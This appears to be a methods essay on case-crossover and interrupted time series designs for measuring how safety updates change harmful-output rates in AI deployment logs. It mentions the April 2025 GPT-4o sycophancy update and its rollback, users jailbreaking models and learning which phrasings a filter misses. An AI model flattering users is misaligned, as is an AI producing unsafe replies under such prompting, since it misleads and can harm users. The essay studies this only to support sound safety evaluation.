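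Growth of 3% a week is realistic. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025, an average of about 3.4% a week.

The traffic offset removes this bias by including N₀ and N₁ in the formula. These must be the numbers of outputs examined, which may differ from total traffic. If a team grades 1% of outputs before the switch and 2% after it, the number of flagged outputs will roughly double even if traffic and the model stay the same. Dividing by the number examined corrects for this too.

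Self-matching cannot do the same job because some users join after the update. Someone who signs up on 20 June can produce harmful outputs only while the update is on, but a case-only analysis would still use the Mondays of 1 and 8 June as referents for that person. When many people are joining, these impossible referents make the update look harmful.

An offset assumes that the number of harmful outputs would rise in proportion to traffic if nothing else changed. This assumption fails if the new traffic is safer or riskier than the old. Suppose the safety change had no effect and the 3% weekly growth came entirely from harmless requests. The number of harmful outputs would stay level, and the count-only analysis would correctly show no effect. The analysis with an offset would show a false reduction of about 6%, because traffic grew while the number of harmful outputs did not.

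Topics can differ enough in risk for a change in their mix to matter. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or undermine their judgement. Software development made up about 40% of the interactions but carried minimal risk of this kind. If its share fell from 40% to 38% and every other topic grew in proportion, the overall rate would rise by about 3% with no change in the model.

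The slower shifts in ChatGPT use matter less over a few weeks. eDiscovery Today reports that non-work messages rose from 53% to 73% of the total between June 2024 and June 2025. If non-work messages were three times as likely as work messages to produce a harmful output, this shift would raise the rate of harmful outputs by about 19% over the year but by only 0.7% over two weeks. School holidays and major news stories could change the mix much faster. An analyst who records each output's topic can stratify by topic as well as weekday, provided the topic labels do not depend on the model's reply.

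### What a causal reading assumes

Shahn, Hernán and Robins (2021), in *A Formal Causal Interpretation of the Case-Crossover Design*, set out the assumptions needed to treat a case-crossover estimate as the effect of an exposure. They imagine a series of trials, each of which randomly assigns everyone who has not yet had the event to receive the exposure or not at a single moment. Such a trial would measure the exposure's immediate effect. They prove that the Mantel-Haenszel estimate approaches the trials' rate ratio multiplied by a bias factor, and give conditions that keep this factor close to 1.

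One condition is that the exposure has no time trend, meaning that in the whole population, movement from unexposed to exposed is as common as movement the other way. Shahn and colleagues consider designs in which the referents always come before the event. The estimate is the number of pairs with exposure only at the time of the event divided by the number with exposure only at the referent time. A permanent update violates the condition because nobody ever moves from exposed to unexposed. The denominator is therefore zero and the estimate is infinite, however well or badly the update works. Using time strata avoids dividing by zero because later days also serve as referents, but exposure still changes in only one direction.

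Another condition is that risk at a given moment does not depend on earlier exposure. Shahn and colleagues define this within groups that share the same baseline traits and the same history of other causes of the event. A permanent update can meet it, because an exposure can last without its effect carrying over from day to day. For example, if a filter checks each request separately, its effect on Tuesday's outputs depends only on whether it is on that Tuesday.

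The condition fails if users adapt. Some may learn within two weeks which phrasings the filter misses, and others may give up and leave. The update's effect then changes over time, and the estimate is an average over the days the strata include, which in the June example are the update's first 16. The estimate would not show whether the benefit lasts until September, which is what a developer most wants to know about a permanent change.

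Kubota and Kelly (2023), in *Bias Due to Within-Subject Exposure Dependency*, simulated patients who took a drug for at least 60 days in a row, with a true rate ratio of 4.0. Standard conditional logistic regression gave odds ratios as high as 7.8. The Mantel-Haenszel method removed this bias. Fixed strata with a shared exposure also avoid it, because the conditional likelihood is then correct. Neither remedy accounts for a trend in risk.

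Because a universal update gives everyone the same exposure history, it avoids a distortion that can arise with most medical exposures. Shahn and colleagues show that if an effect differs between groups, the case-crossover estimate gives too much weight to the group whose members are exposed closest to half the time. In their example, the rate ratio is 2 in one group and 10 in the other. The imaginary trial would give 4.67, but the case-crossover estimate approaches 5.5.

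Shahn and colleagues also assume that the event is rare, even among people at high risk of it, because their analysis follows each person only until the first event. Handling repeated harmful outputs by keeping only the first from each user can therefore mislead. Consider 100 persistent users who each have a 30% chance of producing a harmful output in any week. The expected number of first harmful outputs would be 30, 21, 15 and 10 over four weeks, because fewer users remain who have not yet had one. An update after the second week would appear to halve the rate even if it had no effect. Keeping all the harmful outputs and widening the confidence interval to allow for repeated outputs from the same users is safer.

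### Where to draw the strata

The strata don't have to be calendar months. Braeye and Hens cite studies of Legionnaires' disease that used 21-day blocks with referents on the same weekday, and another that used 28-day blocks with all other days as referents. According to *Core Concepts*, an overview of self-controlled designs in drug research, more reference periods usually make the estimate more precise but can worsen bias from influences that change over time.

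For a single update with a known date, the obvious choice is a block centred on the switch. For an update on 1 June 2026, the 28 days from 18 May to 14 June contain two dates before the switch and two after it for every weekday. Monthly strata gave no estimate for this update, but the centred block gives about as much information as monthly strata give for an update in the middle of the month.

Moving the boundaries may bring in public holidays. Monday 25 May 2026 is Memorial Day in the United States. If the whole service behaved that day as it does at weekends, the holiday would raise the earlier rate for Mondays and create a false reduction of 2.6% in the combined estimate. For an update on 29 June, the centred block runs from 15 June to 12 July, so its Fridays include Juneteenth before the switch and the observed Independence Day holiday, 3 July, after it. Their effects might roughly balance,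 but dropping both days would be safer than relying on that.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers sometimes withdraw a change, and these cases fit the case-crossover design much better. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists two from 2025: the GPT-4o update in April and a version of o4-mini in June, which OpenAI rolled back because content flags had increased. In both cases the update was the harmful exposure and its withdrawal was the safety change, so a rate ratio above 1 would mean that the update had made the model worse.

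According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 29 April that free users were back on the earlier version but paying users were still waiting.

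The update was therefore live for less than the week that Dai and colleagues suggest. Everyone had it in its original form only on Saturday 26 April and most of Sunday 27 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even two days would supply plenty of outputs to grade. But that is a sample of only two days, and a single news story could affect both.

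Monthly strata work badly for this episode. The referents for Friday 25 April would be 4, 11 and 18 April, all before the update. The same is true of every day from 24 to 29 April, because none of those weekdays occurs again before the end of the month. The analysis would leave out the return to the old model in May, which is the most useful feature of the episode. If the rate had been falling by 2% a week for other reasons, the update would have appeared to reduce harm by 4%.

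A 28-day stratum from 14 April to 11 May is better because its Friday referents, 18 April, 2 May and 9 May, lie on both sides of the update. They are not evenly placed around it, so the same 2% weekly fall would appear as a 1.3% increase. The stratum also includes Good Friday on 18 April, Easter Monday on 21 April and, in many countries, the 1 May holiday.

If Good Friday had the weekend traffic and weekend rate of the June example, the three Friday referents would have an average rate of 45.2 per 100,000 instead of 40. An update that raised the Friday rate by 10%, to 44, would then appear to have lowered it by 3%. Dropping Good Friday would solve that problem, but the two remaining referents would both fall after the update.

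A 35-day stratum from 11 April to 15 May would give each day from Friday to Monday two referents before it and two after. The analyst could drop Good Friday and the matching Friday on the other side, 2 May, and keep 11 April and 9 May. A linear trend would still almost cancel. This seems the best of the three choices, although something else is more likely to change over five weeks.

Even a well-placed stratum could not separate the effect of the update from the effect of people's reaction to it. Dai and colleagues describe users who deliberately prompted the model into unsafe replies and posted the results. Such prompts may have increased harmful outputs while the update was live, and curious users might have tried them on the old model too if they had thought of it. A rate ratio for those days would combine the effects of the change in the model and the change in requests.

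Some of the effect may also have outlasted the update. OpenAI says that user memory, which carries information between conversations, sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. If flattering conclusions from that weekend remained in user memory, the days after the rollback would still be partly exposed, and the case-crossover estimate would be too close to 1.

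### Interrupted time series regression

Interrupted time series regression is a more direct method for an update that stays on. The analyst fits a trend to the period before the change, projects it forward, and measures how far later outcomes depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with population size as an offset. With the basic model, they estimated an 11% fall in admissions.

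For daily AI logs, the corresponding model is

expected Y_t = n_t · exp[α + w_t + γt + βx_t + δ(t − T₀)x_t]

As before, n_t and w_t are the outputs examined and the weekday term. γ is the trend before the update, T₀ is the date of the update, e^β is the rate ratio on that date, and δ allows the trend to change afterwards. An analyst who expects a sudden and constant effect can leave out the δ term. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend choosing the form of the effect before looking at the outcome data, because choosing the best-fitting form makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

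Without the subtraction of T₀, β measures the gap between the two trend lines at the start of the series instead of at the switch. The 2016 tutorial left out the subtraction, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) published a corrigendum. Suppose an update in week 20 lowers the rate by 10% at once and by a further 1% each week. Under the uncorrected formula, β would correspond to a rise of about 10%.

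In *Sociodemographic differences in the response to changes in COVID-19 testing guidelines*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2024) provide a close model for analysing AI logs. They studied a Swedish guideline that told vaccinated and recently infected people they generally did not need tests. It took effect on 1 November 2021, and the authorities reversed it on 22 November. Sharma and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression to daily tests among about 1.6 million people, with a population offset, weekday terms and a separate trend for each of the three periods.

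Average testing fell by 33%, from 93 per 100,000 people a day in October to 62 under the guideline, then rose almost fivefold to 294 after the reversal. The arrival of the Omicron variant at the end of the period was also changing testing. The regression estimated a 50% fall on the date the guideline began and a 2.2-fold rise on the date it was reversed. These changes nearly cancel out, as one would expect if the guideline caused both. Same-weekday strata by calendar month would have discarded all of October and December and compared the guideline period only with the last nine days of November.

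The denominator can be something other than a population. *Inhaled corticosteroids for COVID-19* measured how often doctors prescribed the drugs, using the weekly number of COVID-19 consultations as the offset. This is close to dividing harmful outputs by outputs examined. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) also used the method, to look for changes in mood and topics on a forum for people with AI companions after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, though forum posts are very different from graded outputs.

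Estimating a trend requires much more data. The next table assumes a true rate ratio of 0.90, about 25 flagged outputs a day before the update, and only chance variation in the counts. The false reduction applies to an analysis with no trend term.

| Weeks on each side of the switch | False reduction from a 2% weekly fall | 95% interval without a trend term | 95% interval with a trend term |
|---|---|---|---|
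| 1 | 2% | 0.73 to 1.11 | No estimate |
| 2 | 4% | 0.77 to 1.05 | 0.64 to 1.26 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.12 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.77 to 1.05 |

A step exposure and a straight trend are highly correlated over a short period, so their effects are hard to estimate separately. Eight weeks of data on each side of the change with a trend term give about the same precision as two weeks on each side without one. The longer analysis removes a steady trend that would appear as an effect in the shorter one.

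Long stretches without other changes may be hard to find, as the frequent updates to OpenAI's GPT-5 series suggest. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise against extending a time series back into a period with a different trend, even though more data would normally increase precision.

The method also assumes that, without the change, the expected outcome would have kept the same relationship to time and the other observed variables. Earlier data cannot confirm this. *Let Time Tell* (Cho, 2026) studies changes that reach everyone at once, where researchers have to construct the missing comparison from the past. Cho's main concern is a factor that stayed constant throughout the earlier period and then began to vary. The model would have absorbed that factor into its baseline, so the estimated effect of the update would include the effect of the later variation.

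If a log shows a steady 2% weekly fall over the two months before an update, the decline might have continued without the update or ended that day anyway. The two predictions differ by 2% after one week and by 15% after eight. Cho points out that ordinary regression assumes one shape for the trend, so its intervals do not reflect this growing difference. Cho's alternative, Gaussian process regression, allows for a range of curves that fit the earlier data, and its intervals widen as predictions move further from those data. Cho also regards short periods after the change as more credible, because other breaks become more likely with time. The developer can still use a long period before the update to estimate the trend and judge the effect from the first week or two after the update.

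*Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) adds the condition that the change must not affect the variables used to predict the outcome. Traffic is one of these variables if it serves as the offset. An update that makes the model refuse more requests may prompt some users to try again, which adds outputs to the denominator, or drive the riskiest users to another service. If the riskiest users left, the update would lower the harmful-output rate even if the model treated every remaining request as before.

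An analyst can test the method by pretending that the update happened earlier. If the real date is 15 June, the analyst can use only data from before then, set a false date of 18 May, and estimate the effect, which should be zero. Repeating this for many false dates shows how often the method finds a 10% reduction when nothing has happened. This rate is a better guide to the method's reliability than the reported confidence interval, although the test cannot detect a second change that coincided with the real update.

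## Tests of referent rules on simulated and real data

Testing a method with a false start date can show that it finds effects when nothing has changed. Simulations can test more, because the researchers create the events and know what answer each referent rule should give. Epidemiologists have run such tests with pollution and weather data, and a dispute over road deaths shows how much the choice of control days can matter in practice.

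### Weekday cycles and week-to-week variation

Wang and Wang (2020) argue in *Insight into Bias in Time-Stratified Case-Crossover Studies* that time-stratified referents do not control what they call the weekly time trend. They do not mean a weekday cycle, so their claim does not contradict the algebra of same-weekday strata.

In the June example, the weekday cycle raises the harmful-output rate every weekend, but every full week averages 44.4 per 100,000. Week-to-week variation is a change in that weekly average, for instance from 44.4 one week to 48 the next. Same-weekday referents cancel the weekday cycle but not week-to-week variation, because they always compare days from different weeks, such as one Monday with another.

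Wang and Wang used daily levels of five pollutants in Edmonton, Canada, over 3,652 days from April 2000 to March 2010. They split each day's level into the year's average, the month's departure from it, the week's departure from that, and a daily remainder. They drew 5,000 event days at random, chose referents from the same year, month and weekday, and repeated this 1,000 times.

The next table covers runs in which the daily remainder had no effect on events. Events followed no pattern in one set of runs, while in the other they were more likely in years, months and weeks with high pollution. A valid test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives in 1,000 repetitions.

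| Pollutant | No pattern in events: standard model | No pattern in events: adjusted for weekly average | Events vary with average pollution: standard model | Events vary with average pollution: adjusted for weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 4 | 48 | 617 | 47 |
| Nitrogen monoxide | 9 | 35 | 973 | 38 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 16 | 46 | 619 | 43 |
| Ozone | 4 | 59 | 108 | 58 |
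| Fine particles | 42 | 57 | 990 | 51 |

The standard model's point estimates were nearly unbiased when events had no pattern, even though pollution varied a good deal from week to week. They became badly biased when events varied too.

The very low counts in the first column probably have a different cause. Wang and Wang attribute them to overlap bias, by which they mean an incorrect standard error. But the standard model in their paper has a single intercept, so it treats index days and referents as two unrelated samples. Days in the same month tend to have similar pollution, and ignoring that similarity makes the standard error too large. Braeye and Hens ran a similar test with random events but used conditional logistic regression, which avoids this error. In their test, strata of month and weekday gave about the right number of false alarms.

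The bias in the third column is harder to dismiss, although whether it counts as bias depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. In those runs, the pollutant's own weekly average made events more likely. Wang and Wang count this as bias because they define the effect of pollution as what happens within a week. Their definition makes sense if the weekly average stands in for something else, such as the weather, but less sense if a polluted week itself causes more heart attacks.

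Wang and Wang also analysed 9,811 admissions for heart attack in Edmonton, testing 1,375 combinations of pollutant, patient group, season and delay. The standard model gave 140 results with a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the adjusted model gave 75. Chance alone would produce about 69. Oddly, the standard model linked nitrogen dioxide to a higher risk of heart attack in spring (odds ratio 1.09) and a lower risk in autumn (0.84). Week-to-week variation could explain this pattern, but no result from either model remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

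### Why the weekly adjustment fails for a permanent update

Wang and Wang's remedy is to add each week's average exposure to the regression, so that the estimate depends on how each day differs from the rest of its week. This works for ozone, which rises and falls within every week, but a permanent safety update changes exposure within one week at most.

If the update starts on Monday 15 June, the average exposure is 0 in every week before that date and 1 in every week from then on, so it equals the daily exposure on every day. The regression therefore cannot separate the two or estimate the effect of the update.

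If the update starts on Thursday 18 June instead, the average for that week is 4/7, and only the seven days from 15 to 21 June differ from their weekly average. The adjusted estimate depends mainly on whether the rate fell more than usual between Wednesday and Thursday of that week. With 25 flagged outputs a day from 1 to 28 June and a true rate ratio of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval would typically run from 0.77 to 1.06 without the adjustment and from 0.63 to 1.28 with it. Across all starting days from Tuesday to Sunday of that week, the adjustment keeps only 10% to 21% of the information about the update.

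The remedy also removes the effect the developer most wants to measure, because a lasting reduction in harmful outputs is a difference between earlier and later weeks, and the weekly average absorbs that difference. Wang and Wang's warning still applies to deployment logs, since the weekly rates that Williams and colleagues plotted for OpenAI's models vary. But the remedy is useful only for changes that a developer switches on and off within a single week.

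### Trends that remain inside the strata

Braeye and Hens compared four referent rules using Belgian records from 2004 to 2017 of temperature, humidity, wind speed and cases of Legionnaires' disease, a lung infection. Two rules chose days at a fixed distance before and after the event, one at 14 days and the other at a year. The other two used fixed strata, one made up of the same weekday within a month and the other of the same calendar date in every year. They repeated each simulation 5,000 times, with 2,277 events each time.

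In simulations that scattered events at random over the real weather data, both kinds of strata gave unbiased estimates. Referents 14 days away biased the estimates slightly for temperature and humidity, and referents a year away biased them for all three weather variables. The bias comes from the first and last 14 days of the data under the 14-day rule, and from the whole first and last years under the one-year rule. Dropping the events in those periods does not help, because the events closest to the new ends then have the same problem.

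When Braeye and Hens made each day's risk depend on the weather six days earlier, a seasonal pattern and a long-term trend, the ranking changed, and the strata had a larger bias than referents 14 days away. The seasonal risk still changes a little within a month, and temperature changes with it, so the estimated effect of temperature included some of the seasonal change.

Adding a seasonal curve to the month-and-weekday analysis removed the bias, as did adding the year to the calendar-date analysis. Both additions reduced statistical power. Braeye and Hens knew what to model because they had put the trends into the data themselves, whereas a developer analyzing a real log has to guess the shape of the trend.

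Their procedure is still worth copying. A developer could take a log from before the update, choose a false start date, and delete each harmful output after that date with probability 0.1. A good method should then return a rate ratio near 0.90. Repeating this for many dates would show how often the method misses a real effect.

A recent proposal avoids having to guess the trend's shape. Denz, Saatkamp and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetric Pair Matching Design*, pair people whose exposures came at different times, and use each person as the control while the other is exposed. Applied to two groups of users, the method would work as follows. Group A has a trial filter in the first period only, and group B has it in the second period only. If A₁ is group A's harmful-output rate in the first period, and so on, then

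rate ratio = √[(A₁ × B₂) / (A₂ × B₁)]

If group A's rates are 36 and then 32 per 100,000, and group B's are 50 and then 36, the formula gives 0.90. Group B has a higher underlying rate, and both groups' underlying rates fall by 20% between the periods, but both differences cancel in the formula.

Denz and colleagues tested the new design on 1,000 simulated data sets of 20,000 people each, with a true rate ratio of 2.5. In one scenario, exposure and outcome rose and fell at different times of year, much as flu vaccination comes before the flu season. The design gave unbiased estimates despite the trends, and its precision was similar to or better than that of existing methods.

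But the method only works for exposures that end. If everyone receives an update on the same day, there are no valid pairs. A permanent update that reaches group A in June and group B in July doesn't work either, because group A still has the update in July, so it can't serve as an unexposed control.

### Clustered events

Braeye and Hens also ran the opposite test, keeping the real cases of Legionnaires' disease and shuffling the weather so that it could have no effect. All four rules gave unbiased estimates, but all four also produced statistically significant results too often.

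The main reason was that cases came in clusters. Cases averaged fewer than one every two days over the 14 years, but 76 of the 2,277 fell on four dates, probably because of outbreaks. Standard analysis treats 19 cases on one day as 19 separate pieces of evidence about that day's weather, so if the day happened to be humid, humidity looks dangerous. These errors average out over many simulations, which leaves the estimates unbiased, but the confidence interval around any single estimate is much too narrow.

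A quasi-Poisson model corrects the interval by measuring how much the counts vary beyond what chance predicts. With Y_t for the count on day t, μ_t for the fitted count, n for the number of days and p for the number of fitted parameters, it calculates

φ = [1 / (n − p)] · Σ_t (Y_t − μ_t)² / μ_t

and multiplies the standard error by √φ. A value near 1 means the Poisson assumption is about right. In Braeye and Hens's test, this correction brought the number of false alarms closer to the proper level for both kinds of strata.

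A jailbreak could likewise make an update with no effect seem to increase harm. Suppose traffic is constant and a grader flags 25 outputs a day from 1 to 28 June, except on Saturday 20 June, when a jailbreak spreads and it flags 100. If an update on 15 June has no effect, a same-weekday Poisson analysis would still give a rate ratio of 1.21, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.40. The quasi-Poisson correction (φ = 4.2) widens the interval to 0.91 to 1.62 but leaves the estimate unchanged.

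Braeye and Hens recommend removing dates with unexpectedly many events, which would bring the estimate back to 1. Removing them is riskier in safety work, because a day with four times the usual number of harmful outputs may be what the update was supposed to prevent. A developer should at least set the rule for dropping days in advance and report the result with and without those days.

Dropping holidays is easier to justify, because analysts can identify them from the calendar before looking at the outcomes. Perreault and colleagues studied hospital admissions in Toronto from 1996 to 2012 and found that holidays accounted for almost all the unusual days. Without them, the typical size of the shared daily disturbances fell from about 12% to 4%. With holidays included, a standard case-crossover model estimated an implausible protective effect at high levels of fine-particle pollution.

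The quasi-Poisson correction assumes that the extra variation is independent from one day to the next, which is wrong if, for example, a news story raises the rate for a whole week. Suppose weekly averages typically vary by 10% for such reasons, and the analysis compares the two weeks before the update with the two weeks after. If the true rate ratio is 0.90, the interval should be at least as wide as 0.74 to 1.09, however many outputs the developer grades. A quasi-Poisson model of the daily counts would give an interval only about a third as wide. The analyst should treat each week as a single observation, but four weeks provide very little evidence of how much weeks vary.

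### What small strata cost in precision

Janes and colleagues simulated three pollution series to measure how much information shorter strata lose. Each series was 100 days long, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring days. They compared strata of adjacent days with an analysis that used all other days as referents. Relative efficiency, the ratio of the two variances, was about 70% with ten days in a stratum, 40–50% with five, and 10–25% with two.

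These figures are too pessimistic for same-weekday strata in a pollution study. Efficiency is roughly the share of the exposure's variation that occurs within strata. Neighbouring days have similar pollution, so this share is only 48% for five consecutive days. In a series like this one, pollution on days a week apart is almost unrelated, so the share rises to 79% for five such days and 74% for four. Janes and colleagues likewise found that spreading out the days in a stratum improved efficiency.

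For a permanent update, the same figures are far too optimistic. Exposure is the same on almost any two days a week apart, so nearly all the variation is between strata. If the update took effect on 15 June 2026 and each day had the same number of harmful outputs, monthly same-weekday strata would keep about 8% of the information in that year's logs. Adding the 2025 logs would lower this to about 5%, because the extra year contributes nothing to the strata analysis.

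Much of the discarded information may be misleading anyway. In simulations by Perreault and colleagues, analyses with 11 control days per case gave narrower intervals than analyses with three, but performed worst when the underlying risk changed quickly. Only the analyses with three control days seemed unaffected by such changes. Three or four control days, the number provided by monthly same-weekday strata, therefore seem a reasonable compromise for pollution studies. A developer evaluating a permanent update also has a small sample but lacks the same protection from trends.

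### Fatal crashes on 20 April

A dispute over cannabis and road deaths shows how same-weekday controls work on real data, whereas simulations use trends that researchers have chosen. Many cannabis users celebrate on 20 April, often at 4:20 p.m. The University of British Columbia's *Risk of fatal traffic crash higher during annual 4/20 cannabis celebration* (2018) reports that John Staples and Donald Redelmeier examined 25 years of US crash data and found more fatal crashes on that date.

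Staples and Redelmeier compared the hours after 4:20 p.m. on 20 April with the same hours on 13 and 27 April, which fall on the same weekday as 20 April. *Is 4/20 deadly?* (Harper and Palayew, 2018) reports that the study counted 1,369 drivers in fatal crashes on 20 April and 2,453 on the two control days combined, from 1992 to 2016. The relative risk was 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.19). The three dates form a fixed stratum in each year, so overlap bias is not a concern.

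Harper and Palayew reproduced the 12% increase but questioned its precision. They recalculated the uncertainty using several methods that allow for overdispersion, and every resulting interval was consistent with no effect. Some of these methods treat differences between years as noise, such as the extra fatal crashes when 20 April falls on a weekend, even though the matching removes these differences. One method avoided this problem by grouping the days by year, and it led to the same conclusion.

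The choice of control days also changed the result. *420 update* (Harper, 2019) summarises the published reanalysis, in which the excess shrank when Harper and Palayew widened the control period. With the original control days, the ratio was 1.12, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.28. Adding days two weeks before and after lowered the ratio to 1.05, and using all other days of the year lowered it to 0.98. The excess on 4 July, by contrast, remained clear with every set of control days.

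In their reply, *Crashes on cannabis celebration day*, Staples and Redelmeier (2019) accepted that the absolute risks on 20 April must be modest because most Americans do not celebrate it. But they argued that distant or unmatched control days can be misleading, since weather, daylight and travel patterns change over the year, and crashes are more common at weekends and in summer.

This objection is strong against using all other days of the year but weak against using days two weeks away, which fall on the same weekday and in nearly the same season. For the ratio to fall from 1.12 to 1.05, the days two weeks away must have had roughly 13% more drivers in fatal crashes than the days one week away. That gap is as large as the supposed effect of 20 April, and no celebration explains it. The data seem too noisy to show whether the celebration causes fatal crashes.

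Harper and Palayew made the same point by applying the original comparison to every day of the year. Independence Day and Labor Day stood out, as expected, but so did 25 May, 14 July and 18 December.

They also asked what share of drivers would have to be under the influence of cannabis to cause a 12% increase. If cannabis doubles the risk of a fatal crash and 3% of drivers have used it on a normal day, the share would have to reach about 15% on 20 April. A similar check could rule out some claims about safety updates. If a new filter blocks only 4% of the outputs that would have been harmful, it cannot by itself have reduced harmful outputs by 10%.

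A later study, *Cannabis April 20th Celebration and Related Emergency Department Visits* (Lin, Jena and colleagues, 2025), used the same control days with an outcome more closely tied to cannabis. It counted cannabis-related emergency visits among Americans with commercial insurance from 2016 to 2023. There were 663 visits on 20 April and an average of 568.5 on the control dates, a ratio of 1.17 (interval 1.04 to 1.30). The same calculation gave ratios of 1.00 for 20 March and 1.01 for 20 May, when no effect was expected.

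Two placebo dates are a much weaker check than a year of them, but the choice of outcome probably helped. Most fatal crashes have nothing to do with cannabis, so their ordinary variation can hide a small effect. For the same reason, a developer who changes how a model handles self-harm should look for the effect in self-harm outputs before the total for all harms.

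## Weekly cycles in the logs of AI assistants

The June example assumes that an assistant produces 30% fewer turns on a weekend day than on a weekday, and that a weekend turn is 50% more likely to be harmful. Both numbers are hypothetical, but usage data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the first is roughly realistic for chat assistants. There appears to be no published measurement of the second, although good evidence shows that people use assistants for different things at weekends.

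### Volume and mix

Suppose requests fall into types, such as coding, homework and relationship advice. On day t, let n_t be the number of outputs, s_kt the share of them that answer requests of type k, and h_k the chance that an output of that type is harmful. The expected number of harmful outputs is

n_t · Σ_k s_kt · h_k

Traffic volume, n_t, or traffic mix, s_kt, can change on weekends. Dividing by n_t, as a traffic offset does, removes the effect of volume but leaves Σ_k s_kt · h_k, which depends on the mix. Same-weekday strata remove the weekly effects of both, provided the mix is similar from one Monday to the next.

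A single change can affect both the volume and the mix of traffic. For example, a weekday might have 10 million turns, 4,000 of them harmful. If Saturday has 3 million fewer harmless coding turns and is otherwise the same, the count of harmful outputs stays at 4,000, but the rate rises from 40 to 57 per 100,000 turns.

### How far traffic falls at weekends

The best evidence on volume comes from public records of requests to language models. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released unsampled records of 6.12 billion requests, made from April 2025 to April 2026 on a platform that hosts models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and lower overnight and at weekends. The paper gives no ratio of weekend to weekday traffic, but readers can calculate one from the released data.

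The weekly cycle seems to come from people more than from software. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 213 days of traffic from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Chat volume peaked on weekdays and fell at weekends. Requests through the programming interface (API), many of them probably automated, came in irregular bursts with no weekly pattern. About 95% of all requests came through the API, so the combined total would largely hide the cycle in chat.

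The denominator should be outputs, not requests, because a failed request produces nothing to grade. In that trace, more than 5% of requests to the ChatGPT conversation service failed. If failures are more common on busy weekdays, dividing by requests makes weekdays look safer than they are.

Some services may have little weekly cycle. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FineServe*, studied 1.48 billion requests to a global marketplace for models over four months and saw no pronounced daily or tidal pattern in volume. They attribute this to the platform's global coverage. Global coverage is a good explanation for steady volume across the day, since it is always daytime somewhere, but a weaker one for steady volume across the week, because most of the world takes the same two days off. Automated traffic could explain both patterns.

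The only weekday figure found for the large chat assistants comes from Profound, a vendor that sells analysis of AI assistants to marketers. It reports that about 77% of 300,000 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini took place on weekdays, compared with the 71% expected from an even spread. This implies that a weekend day has about 25% fewer conversations than a weekday, close to the 30% in the June example. The figure is tentative because the conversations come from a panel whose members may not be typical. About 70% of the conversations took place on desktop computers, which may exaggerate the weekday share if people rely more on their phones at weekends.

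OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a public page on how individuals use ChatGPT, gives usage figures by month and quarter, which can't show weekly cycles. However, OpenAI and other developers can count their own traffic by day, so measuring volume is the easier problem.

### What people ask for at weekends

Microsoft has published the most detailed account of how requests change with time. In *It's About Time*, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, from 7 January to 25 September 2025, excluding enterprise accounts. They used automated classifiers to give each conversation one of 30 topic labels, including "no topic" for vague conversations, and then ranked the topics from most to least common.

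In August, programming ranked above games on weekdays and the reverse was true at weekends, so clearly that a reader could pick out the weekends from the chart alone. On desktop computers, "Work and Career" was the top topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and "Technology" was the top topic at other times. Religion and philosophy ranked higher late at night. On phones, health was the top topic at every hour.

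These hourly changes matter on the day a developer deploys an update. If the update starts at 5 p.m., requests before it come mostly from the working day and requests after it mostly from the evening. A comparison within that day could not separate the effect of the update from the effect of the working day ending, and matching whole days by weekday would not help. The simplest solution is to drop that day from the analysis.

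Microsoft sampled about 144,000 Copilot conversations every day, whatever the traffic, so the data cannot show whether Copilot is busier on Tuesdays than on Sundays. A fixed daily sample is convenient for studying rates because each day has the same denominator, but it gives quiet days too much weight in an average. In the June example, this sampling would put the average harmful-output rate for a full week at 45.7 per 100,000 turns, when the true figure is 44.4.

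The results are also limited because they are ranks, and the formula for the harmful-output rate requires each topic's share of conversations. A topic can grow from 12% to 20% of conversations and stay in second place, or move up three places when its share changes by half a percentage point.

The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, both in chat and in Cowork, an agent product (Anthropic, 2026). Business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks made up a smaller share at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice made up a larger share. The shift was largest in high-income countries. Personal use also rose at weekends in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but from a lower weekday share, with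 less debugging and more gaming and quantitative trading.

The mix of users changes over the week, as do the topics. In *When Do We Talk to AI?*, Elmalech, Gomez and Klein (2026) found that younger ChatGPT users were more active at weekends. If younger users are more likely to test a model's limits, the weekend rate could rise even within a single topic.

One company's weekly pattern may not apply to another's product. The vendor Profound reports that programming rises slightly at weekends on Claude, from 35% to 37% of conversations, although it falls below games on Copilot. Profound also reports that the largest change on ChatGPT is in writing, which drops from 28% to 21%.

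### Harmful outputs by weekday

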